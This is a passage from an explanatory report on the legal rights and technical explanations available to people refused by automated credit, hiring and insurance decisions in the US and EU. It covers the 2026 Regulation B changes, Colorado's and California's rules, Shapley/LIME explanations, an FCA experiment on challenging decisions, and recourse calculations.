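Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons after the withdrawal, because the circulars only interpreted a statute and a regulation that require them. Regulation B has no exception for complex models, and a court could reach the 2022 circular's conclusion from the regulation's text alone. But the regulator no longer has a current statement saying it would reject complexity as an excuse, and lenders may reasonably expect less enforcement.

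### The end of the effects test in credit

Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". This gave lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory models.

The CFPB removed the test in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, which now covers only statements that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms on a prohibited basis. It also stopped for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Those programmes were one way for a lender to see whether people its model would refuse repay their loans, and a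 lender can still test this by lending to applicants of every race with little credit history.

The CFPB's main argument for dropping the effects test is that ECOA's wording does not support it. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of an action, as the employment law does with the phrase "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits and has no comparable phrase. The CFPB also argued that the threat of liability could push lenders to consider race when they design policies, or deter them from trying cheaper and newer methods.

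Opponents cite a 1976 Senate committee report from the act's history. It said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it named *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The CFPB accepts that the report supports the effects test but gives the statute's wording more weight. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators of both parties read the act as allowing the effects test for fifty years, and that Congress amended the act during that time without changing that reading. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. The textual argument is serious, but it is unusual for a committee to name in its report the case whose rule it wants courts to follow.

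About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. Two groups of plaintiffs have since sued. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues in federal court in Washington that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB analysed costs and benefits inadequately and skipped a required small-business panel, and that its acting director lacked authority to issue the rule. NCLC notes that this suit does not ask for temporary relief. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs.

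In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many lenders that are not banks, also ended its disparate-impact enforcement. Borrowers can still sue for disparate impact under ECOA, but they must persuade a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. Mortgage applicants have a firmer basis for suing under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, the remaining protection comes mostly from state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes.

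The amended rule did not change the duty to send adverse action notices or the ban on disparate treatment. Under the new commentary, that ban still covers a neutral criterion if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. This standard is close to the constitutional test in the Massachusetts veterans case, and a machine-learning model will rarely violate it. The seasonal worker can learn that his employment record counted against him, but he has no federal disparate-impact claim that the CFPB would recognise.

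### What job applicants and insurance customers can demand

No general federal law requires an American employer to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected or whether software was involved. Employment law still allows disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. A rejected job applicant therefore has a stronger claim in principle than a rejected borrower, but receives no document that might reveal it.

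The FCRA gives job applicants rights when an employer buys a background report from another company, but not when the employer calculates a score itself from the CV. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights, which gives the applicant a chance to dispute an error before the decision becomes final. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB took the view that algorithmic scores bought from outside companies could also count as such reports. It withdrew the circular on the same day as the two on credit notices, so courts will have to decide whether a screening vendor's score gives applicants these rights.

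New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to announce a covered tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

Insurance customers also depend mainly on the FCRA. An insurer must send a notice if a credit report leads it to refuse cover or charge more, and many states also require it to state up to four reasons. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a first premium counts as charging more only if it exceeds what the customer would have paid had the insurer ignored their credit, which excludes many people. If the premium is $700 with excellent credit and $1,000 with credit left out, a customer whose middling credit brings the price to $900 pays $200 more than the best-rated customer but gets no notice.

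A price that depends on a postcode or the colour of a car does not trigger the FCRA. The Asian driver with the red car could pay his extra premium for years without anyone telling him that the colour mattered. Customers can dispute errors in a claims-history report, but that would not help him.

### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado will give rejected applicants several of the missing rights through *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaced the state's 2024 AI act, which never took effect, though many online guides still describe it. The new act drops the earlier one's requirements for reasonable care, impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The act does not make its start date conditional on the state finishing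 its rules in time, although the law firm says it does.

The act covers technology that "materially influences" a decision on credit, employment, insurance, housing and several other services. The model's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The act applies even if a human makes the final choice, so it would cover a model that ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads only the top of the list.

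A firm must first give notice that it uses such a system, though a prominent public notice near the application form is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the firm has 30 days to describe the decision and the model's role in plain language. Within that time, it must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name, its developer and the sources of personal data. On request, the applicant can get instructions for correcting inaccurate data and a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

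This is a large change for job applicants, but the act does not entitle them to the principal reasons for a rejection. An employer could say that a model ranked the applicant below the interview threshold, and the act's text would not clearly require it to add that a career gap caused the low ranking. Borrowers will still get reasons under ECOA. A lender's federal notice will satisfy Colorado law only if it also contains what the state requires, which the lender can add in a short statement.

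The right to correction covers facts and excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The woman with the thin file could not use it to demand a higher score because the model underrates people with short histories. She would have to make that argument in the human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to override the decision, consider relevant available evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not simply default to it. Her six years of rent receipts could matter in the review, though the act does not oblige the reviewer to change the decision.

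The act does not define "commercially reasonable". If 10,000 rejected applicants each asked an employer for a 15-minute review, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A lender with fifty requests would struggle to justify a refusal on the same grounds. The exception may therefore weaken the right most in high-volume hiring, where a person is least likely to have read the application before it was rejected.

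Insurance customers gain little from the new act, because insurers subject to Colorado's 2021 law on external data and models automatically comply with the act in their insurance business. The 2021 law requires testing, which is no substitute for a customer's right to an explanation or a review. The insurance commissioner may write new disclosure rules.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, a firm usually gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for enforcement in 2026–27. An applicant whose request goes unanswered can complain but cannot sue under the act, although existing discrimination law still applies.

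### The fight over Colorado's rules

The attorney general published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised interim draft on 6 October. The August version would require human review to be staffed and documented, with an independent reviewer where feasible, according to the law firm Seyfarth. It would also let people see the scores, rankings and predictions a model produced about them. At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups complained of conflicts with existing law and too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

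The most detailed business objections are in the US Chamber of Commerce's letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The interim draft presumes that a model materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the model's output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently.

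Agreement between a model's recommendation and a reviewer's decision is weak evidence that the model influenced the reviewer. If a model recommends refusing 60% of applicants, and a reviewer who ignores the recommendation also refuses 60% on unrelated grounds, the two will still agree on 60% of the reviewer's refusals. But the draft lets a firm rebut the presumption of influence with evidence of independent review, and the firm has those records while the applicant does not. Without the presumption, an applicant might have to prove what a reviewer was thinking before getting any rights.

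Crenshaw's argument about human review is weaker. He writes that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the draft goes further. But the act's definition also requires the reviewer to consider the evidence, understand the output's limits and main factors, and not default to the output. Checking that reviewers do this probably requires some documentation.

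The Chamber also wants firms to disclose categories of data sources instead of names, and to withhold final scores that might help people reverse-engineer a model. But an applicant who learns only that "public records" counted against her does not know which court or database to contact for a correction. One person's score reveals little about a model, although thousands of scores together could reveal more. The Chamber's request for at least twelve months to comply is easier to defend, since the final rules may not appear until shortly before they take effect. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the promise does not bind him.

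### California's opt-out and appeal

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy act, also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, they cover fewer firms and decisions than Colorado's act but give stronger rights where they do. The rules apply only to businesses that exceed a size threshold, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, or handle personal data on a large scale, and only when the technology replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

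An employer would fall outside the rules if its recruiter carefully checked every recommendation, but probably not if the recruiter never opened the application ranked 400th. Colorado's law would cover both employers if the ranking affected the result.

Where the rules apply, the business must explain what the system does and which categories of data affect its output before using the system. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed their data, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must also let people either opt out in favour of another process or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. This is firmer than Colorado's right to a commercially reasonable review.

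The exceptions matter most in hiring. An employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system only to assess ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Researchers have struggled to establish whether hiring models work, and a rejected applicant has almost no means of testing the employer's claim. The rules do not cover insurance decisions. They also protect borrowers much less than the list of covered services suggests, because California's privacy act exempts much financial and credit-report data. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out that Colorado's act covers some of the data that California exempts.

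### Europe's right to contest an automated decision

In European law, an applicant's rights depend on the use of personal data and automation rather than on whether the decision concerns credit. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask a firm for a copy of their data and have inaccuracies corrected, whether the firm is a bank, an insurer or an employer. Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

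The right has broad exceptions. A firm may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must provide suitable safeguards. The firm must also supply "meaningful information about the logic involved".

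A bank could buy a score from a credit bureau, have an employee refuse everyone who scored low, and argue that the decision was not "solely" automated because a person had made it. The bureau could argue that it had only supplied a score and made no decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case against SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judgment leaves unclear how much influence a score must have when it is one of many inputs.

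In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A bare formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every computational step. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, showing how far different data would have changed the result, might be adequate. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

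By this standard, a European lender might have to tell the woman with the credit card that a balance below 40% of her limit would have changed the outcome. An American lender could simply write "proportion of balance to credit limit is too high". However, applicants receive the American notice without having to request it, even if a human underwriter made the decision.

For consumer loans, the EU has largely dropped the requirement that a decision be fully automated before the borrower can contest it. Its revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets a borrower demand an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The directive does not cover mortgages. Britain, by contrast, passed an act in 2025 that permits most fully automated decisions as long as the firm offers safeguards such as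 human intervention.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. It applies when a firm bases a significant adverse decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person was involved. The firm must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing life and health insurance, but not those used for pricing motor or home insurance. The act does not give the applicant a right to a new decision.

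The rules for these high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, and the right in Article 86 depends on that classification, so applicants cannot count on the right before December 2027. A lawyer could still argue that it already applies, because Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act.

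### Rights by sector and jurisdiction

The American federal rows describe current law. "Own data" means access to the information behind the decision.

| Where and for what | Notice of a model | Reasons | Own data | Correction | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, credit | No | Yes, principal reasons | Credit bureau file | Credit bureau file | No |
| US federal, hiring | No | No | Outside background report | Outside background report | No |
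| US federal, insurance | No | Limited notice if a credit report raises the price; many states require reasons | Credit or claims report | Credit or claims report | No |
| Colorado, credit and hiring, from January 2027 | Yes | Model's role; principal reasons for credit under federal law | Yes | Yes, except scores and opinions | If commercially reasonable |
| Colorado, insurance | No new right for most customers | No new right | No new right | No new right | No new right |
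| California, hiring and some credit, from January 2027 | Yes, if the model replaces human judgment | How the model produced its output, on request | Yes | Yes, under general privacy law | Appeal or opt-out, with a broad hiring exception |
| California, insurance | Not covered | Not covered | General privacy law, with exemptions | General privacy law, with exemptions | Not covered |
| EU, consumer credit | Yes, if fully automated | Yes, if any automated processing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if any automated processing |
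| EU, hiring | If fully automated; more widely from December 2027 | If fully automated; more widely from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | If fully automated |
| EU, life and health insurance | If fully automated; more widely from December 2027 | If fully automated; more widely from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | If fully automated and significant |
| EU, motor and home insurance | If fully automated and significant | If fully automated and significant | Yes | Yes | If fully automated and significant |

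## Tests of explanations: are the stated reasons accurate and usable?

American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing an application, but they have a lot of freedom in choosing a few reasons from a model with hundreds of inputs. According to the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived blog post, the official examples of how to choose them date from 1982, long before lenders used boosted trees. Researchers have since tested whether the reasons match what the model did, and whether people can use them to spot a wrong decision.

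### From a score to a few reasons

A common method uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. In lending, each feature is assigned a share of the difference in predicted risk between the applicant and a comparison applicant.

Suppose the model predicts a 4% risk of default for an approved applicant who has ten years of credit history and uses 30% of her card limit. It predicts 15% for the refused applicant, who has 14 months of history and uses 80% of hers. The software divides the 11-point difference among the model's inputs by starting with the approved applicant's values and swapping in the refused applicant's one at a time.

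| Order of swaps | Added by short history | Added by high card use |
|---|---|---|
| History, then card use | 2 points (4% to 6%) | 9 points (6% to 15%) |
| Card use, then history | 6 points (9% to 15%) | 5 points (4% to 9%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 points | 7 points |

High card use is therefore her main reason. The order matters because the two features interact, and averaging over every order avoids choosing one arbitrarily. Twenty features have more than two quintillion orders, so programs such as SHAP, the best known, approximate the average or use the structure of decision trees to calculate it.

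The lender then combines similar features, which can change the ranking. If three measures of late payment add 3, 2.5 and 2 points and card use adds 4, card use is the top single feature, but late payments rank first as a group, with 7.5 points. *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, by the online lending company Upstart, describes adding up the SHAP values within each group, ranking the groups by how much they hurt the applicant, and matching them to prepared messages.

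Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that adding up the values does not always give the same answer as treating the group as one player. Suppose a 6-point penalty applies only when three features are all bad, and two of them describe card use. Each feature gets 2 points, so card use totals 4. If the software instead swaps the two card features together, as one player, card use and the third feature get 3 points each.

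### Who is the comparison?

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley method for credit refusal notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later applied for a patent. Their example compares a refused applicant with a strong one who is at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a comparison near the approval cut-off, because a notice should show where the applicant fell short of approval rather than how they differ from an excellent borrower.

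Even when refused applicants are compared only with people who narrowly passed, the stated reason can depend on which of those people are chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files, trained a boosted-tree model on them, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 random people who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 narrow passers whom the model's trees treated most like the applicant. Switching between the two groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants, but for only about 7% when they replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults.

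One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had a seriously overdue account, used 53% of his card limit, and had held his oldest account for more than 24 years. When he was compared with random applicants who passed, his late payments counted most and the age of his file came second. His card use did not count against him, because those applicants also used 53% of their limits on average. When he was compared with similar applicants who passed, card use became the main reason and late payments came second, because those applicants had all paid late too but used only 27% of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov picked him because his reasons changed so much, so he is not typical.

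Both sets of reasons describe the same model correctly. The comparison with similar people is probably more useful to him, because it shows how people with late payments on file still got approved.

The same choice arises in hiring. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares candidates with the advantaged group rather than the average candidate, because a candidate can differ from the average without any biased treatment. But its explanations come from a linear model fitted to the hiring system's scores. They are accurate for the linear model by construction, but their accuracy for the hiring system depends on how closely the linear model reproduces those scores.

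### Features that share the blame

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a notice based on Shapley values leaves out the most useful reason. Suppose a short history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet lowering card use alone would remove all 4. If the card balance is a credit bureau's mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

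Ranking features by the effect of fixing each one alone would work in this case but fail when either of two bad features is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing one would then change nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its method by the notice's purpose, because the mathematics does not determine which method is right.

Correlated features cause a similar problem. If an applicant's card balance and share of credit limit used nearly always rise together, a model can rely on either and make almost the same predictions. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The AUC varied only from 0.774 to 0.781. The strongest and weakest features kept similar ranks, but the ranks of those in the middle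 changed from model to model. The study ranked features over all accounts, not for individual people, but it suggests that the first reason on a notice is more dependable than the third or fourth.

### Explanation methods disagree

The main alternative to SHAP is LIME, which generates many hypothetical applicants similar to the real one, scores each with the model, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied both methods to a model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The methods agreed on eight of the ten most important features but only one of the top three. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50, so some of the difference may be due to chance. On a German credit dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties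 of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared only six of its top ten features with SHAP.

Disagreement alone does not show which method is wrong. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested open-source tools and tools from seven companies on models trained on American credit bureau records. They checked whether improving the features each tool identified lowered predicted risk more than improving random features did. They also checked whether applicants with similar values on the identified features had been refused too.

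Some tools did well on both tests, while others did no better than picking features at random. The tools that did well all used SHAP and chose the features that raised the applicant's predicted risk most. The weaker ones used LIME or ranked SHAP values by size regardless of sign, and they did poorly on complex models. Ignoring the sign is an odd choice for a refusal notice, because a feature that helped the applicant can be listed first. For example, if a long record of payments lowers someone's risk by 5 points and a high balance raises it by 3, the payment record would come first.

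The good tools often picked different features for the same applicant, but most disagreements disappeared once the researchers grouped related features. For example, one tool might pick 30-day mortgage arrears and another 60-day arrears, but a notice would describe both as "mortgage delinquency". This is reassuring about carefully chosen tools, but beating random features is a weak test. The study also could not test how well features translate into standard phrases, because the credit bureau had masked some feature names.

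### When the phrase is wrong

The applicant with the 24-year-old account shows how that step can fail. The age of his file counted against him because the simulation made young files less risky for people with high card use. A lender that automatically translated "age of file" into "length of credit history too short" would give him a false reason.

Upstart says it scores how well a phrase such as "balances too high" fits the applicant's own data, and chooses a different phrase if low balances were the problem. When an input is missing, its notice cites a lack of information instead of implying that the applicant's savings were too small, which matters for people with thin credit files. Upstart's page gives no figures on how often these checks change a notice or how often a wrong phrase gets through.

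The right phrase also depends on the model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compared three language models with a boosted-tree model and found that mostly the same features mattered in each, but some had opposite effects in different models. A lender that changed models and kept its old phrases could start sending wrong reasons.

Pratama and Tseng asked phi-2, a small language model from 2023, to turn SHAP and LIME results into prose. In the case they checked, an applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount. The text attributed the high risk partly to age, income and the purpose of the loan, although all three had lowered the predicted risk. It didn't mention the size of the loan, which had raised the predicted risk most. One case with an old model cannot show how often current models make such mistakes, but lenders can and should check automatically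 whether the text matches the sign of each feature's contribution. Upstart says it uses a language model only to draft standard messages, which a person then edits.

Pratama and Tseng also worry that income raised the predicted risk of some applicants and lowered that of others, with the more common direction accounting for only 53% of cases. Much of this variation is probably harmless, because a low income should raise someone's risk relative to the average applicant and a high income should lower it.

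### Are explanations worse for minorities?

LIME and similar methods explain a complex model by building a simpler imitation of it. Fidelity is how often the imitation gives the same answer as the original. Like accuracy, it can be high on average but low for a small group.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured fidelity by group on four common datasets. It found gaps of up to 7% between groups, and fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the average. These figures probably differ because they come from different measures. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) describes two measures, one that averages the differences between groups and one that takes the largest departure from the overall average.

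A likely cause of less accurate explanations for small groups, at least with methods that imitate the whole model at once, is that developers fit the imitation to minimise its average disagreement with the model. Small groups have little effect on that average, just as they have little effect on the average error minimised when a model is trained. A minority applicant could therefore get both a less accurate decision and a less accurate explanation of it. This problem applies less directly to SHAP, which uses the credit model itself in its calculations.

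*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes comparing other qualities of explanations by group, such as whether repeated requests produce the same explanation. It does not treat every difference as unfair, because explanations for one group may, for example, need to mention more features.

### How an accurate explanation can hide a proxy

Congress required lenders to give reasons partly because it expected them to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Shanklin and colleagues note that this mainly works against direct discrimination, since a lender that refuses someone because of race must either admit it or lie. A model that discriminates through proxies can produce true reasons that don't reveal the discrimination.

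Composite features can make the stated reasons incomplete. Pratama and Tseng's model relied heavily on the loan grade, a lender's internal rating from A to G, while a previous default ranked only 16th of 17 features. They argue that the grade already reflects previous defaults, so a notice based on the ranking would omit them even though they affected the decision. A grade that reflected the applicant's neighbourhood could also hide a proxy for race.

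A proxy can also be spread thinly over many variables, as in Gillis's mortgage data. If thirty such variables each add 0.2 points to an applicant's risk, they add 6 points in total, but none will appear in a list of four reasons. Results from an earlier paper in the same project as the test of seven companies are consistent with this. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) followed recommendations to drop the few features that explanation tools had linked most strongly to group disparities. The new models were not significantly fairer and predicted much less accurately.

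Pratama and Tseng cite research showing that a dishonest lender could go further and build a model that fools both SHAP and LIME. These methods test a model on artificial applicants with unusual combinations of features, so a developer can design the model to detect those applicants and make unbiased decisions about them, while still discriminating against real people.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for decisions this important, developers should use models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In an ordinary scorecard, where features don't interact, each feature's contribution is a difference in points, so the order in which features are swapped doesn't matter. Nor does the explanation rely on a second model that might imitate the scorecard inaccurately. The choice of comparison still matters, as it did for the woman whose main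 problem was either card use or length of history, depending on which official method was used. A scorecard also shows the weight on a postcode, but not how much of that weight comes from race.

The main objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes. In Pratama and Tseng's tests, logistic regression wrongly classed 570 of 5,095 good borrowers as defaulters, compared with 40 for their complex model. It also missed 473 of 1,422 defaults, compared with 364. A clear explanation does little for someone whom a better model would have approved. But the tests did not include more flexible interpretable models, which can be more accurate than plain logistic regression. A lender should try one of those before claiming that it needs an opaque model.

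### Can people spot a wrong decision?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help the applicant. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this online with 8,860 UK adults in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Participants imagined they were the applicant in five loan decisions and accepted or challenged each one. They knew the algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for correct answers.

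The algorithm was a small decision tree, built from real credit files to predict missed payments in the next year. Two of its decisions were right, one an approval and one a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- The algorithm used false data, a debt collection account that the applicant's profile showed did not exist.
- It relied only on debt collection accounts, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low card use.
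- It failed to consider relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm considered, with the importance and direction of each. The third gave both kinds of information, but only for the features considered, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

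| | All data | Features used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Correct over all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
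| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |

More detail about the algorithm made people more confident but, on average, less accurate. They did learn something from the detail, since about 85% of those who saw the features used could name the most important one, compared with 67% of those who saw all the data. But knowing the most important feature did not help them notice that the algorithm relied on it too much. More than 90% of people in every group judged the two correct decisions correctly, so they were not just challenging every refusal.

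Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether it was followed instead of asking whether it makes sense. The best evidence is the difference between the last two columns, whose explanations were identical except for the rule. Adding the rule cut successful challenges to the algorithm's reliance on one feature by 12 points. The comparison with the first column is harder to interpret because only that explanation listed features the algorithm had ignored, next to the average for past applicants, which may have made a £280,000 income stand out.

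The experiment had one example of each error, and a very high income is a more obvious clue than most real applicants could point to. People refused a real loan also know their own finances and have more reason to object than the participants did. Every group received an explanation, but none received an American-style list of four reasons. The "features used" format, the closest to an American notice, slightly helped people find false data but made them worse at challenging bad logic. If a lender misjudges a seasonal worker because of his employment record, the error is in the logic, so a clearer account of the rule could make him less likely to object to it.

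### What people like and what they need

Other recent studies measure people's opinions of explanations. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants chose which of two statements about changes that would not have altered a loan decision they found more useful. For example, a woman with four existing loans is told that the bank would still have refused her with three or two. The paper reports that people prefer more elaborate versions of these explanations. Such a statement could save her from paying off a loan when doing so would not change the decision, but it gives her no reason to think the refusal was a mistake.

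*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) used written scenarios, including one about a 67-year-old retiree who asks her bank's chatbot why it refused her a loan. It tested two features that researchers often recommend for explanations: contrasting the decision with the alternative and mentioning only a few causes. It concluded that their effect depends on the setting and the person. The FCA experiment gives reason for caution about such ratings, because participants who more often rated the information as sufficient were worse at catching errors.

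Most explanations assume the decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes an applicant who accepts that she would probably default and wants to improve her finances from one who believes she would have repaid. It argues that LIME and counterfactual explanations are of limited use to the second applicant. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly describes a woman refused for "insufficient credit history" who understands the decision but has no evidence with which to challenge it. It might help her more to know how often the model wrongly refuses people with short histories, but the lender may not know this because it doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

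## Recourse calculations: what a rejected person could change

A recourse calculation searches for changes to a rejected applicant's data that would make the model approve them. It can show how far an applicant would have to reduce their card use, and whether any reduction would be enough, which a notice that cites high card use leaves out. Researchers also run the calculation for everyone a model rejects, to find out how many people have no way to get approved and whether some groups have to change more than others.

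### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell described the basic method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They keep the trained model f as it is and look for an altered version x′ of the applicant's data x that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target score)² + distance(x, x′).

The squared term keeps the score close to the one the applicant needs, and the distance keeps the changes small. The program raises λ in steps until the score is close enough to the target. The distance is

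Σ |change in feature k| / (median absolute deviation of feature k).

The median absolute deviation is the typical gap between a person's value and the median, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute changes also tends to give answers that change only a few features.

Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 4H − 5U is at least 1, where H is the length of their credit history in decades and U is the share of their credit limit in use. An applicant who has 6 years of history and uses 50% of her limit scores 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1, so the lender rejects her. She would pass if she cut her use to 28% of her limit, because 2.4 − 1.4 = 1. She would also pass with 8.75 years of history if she still used 50%.

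The answer she gets depends on how large each change is relative to the typical deviation. If that deviation is 8 years for history and 20 percentage points for card use, 2.75 more years of history is a distance of 0.34, while cutting card use by 22 points is a distance of 1.1. The search would therefore return the longer history, although paying down her card would also be enough. Wachter and colleagues recognised that a counterfactual may depend on something the person cannot change, and suggested offering several different ones. In their test on law students' grades, some counterfactuals changed Black students' race. This is evidence that race affected the prediction, but the students could not act on it.

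Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to changes a person could make:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x).

Here a is the change and A(x) is the set of changes open to that person. The set might exclude changes to age, allow someone to gain a degree but not lose one, and require a whole number of credit cards. When the length of history is fixed, the search returns the useful answer, 28%.

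Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change in percentiles. If 50% card use puts an applicant above 70% of people and 28% would put her above 45%, the change is 25 percentile points. When a change involves several features, their audits use the largest shift in any one of them.

### People who cannot change the decision

Another applicant has 2 years of history and uses 10% of his limit. He scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and cutting his card use to zero would raise his score only to 0.8, so his prediction is fixed, though his file contains no sign that he handles credit badly. If he keeps using 10%, he will pass in 1.75 years, when his history reaches 3.75 years. Under this rule, nobody with less than 2.5 years of history can pass.

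Whether a rejected applicant has recourse on paper can depend on whether waiting counts as an action. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives examples in which a person's account history can lengthen as long as their age rises with it. An audit under that rule could record an applicant as having recourse, which is little help if they need the loan this year. A lender should report such waits separately.

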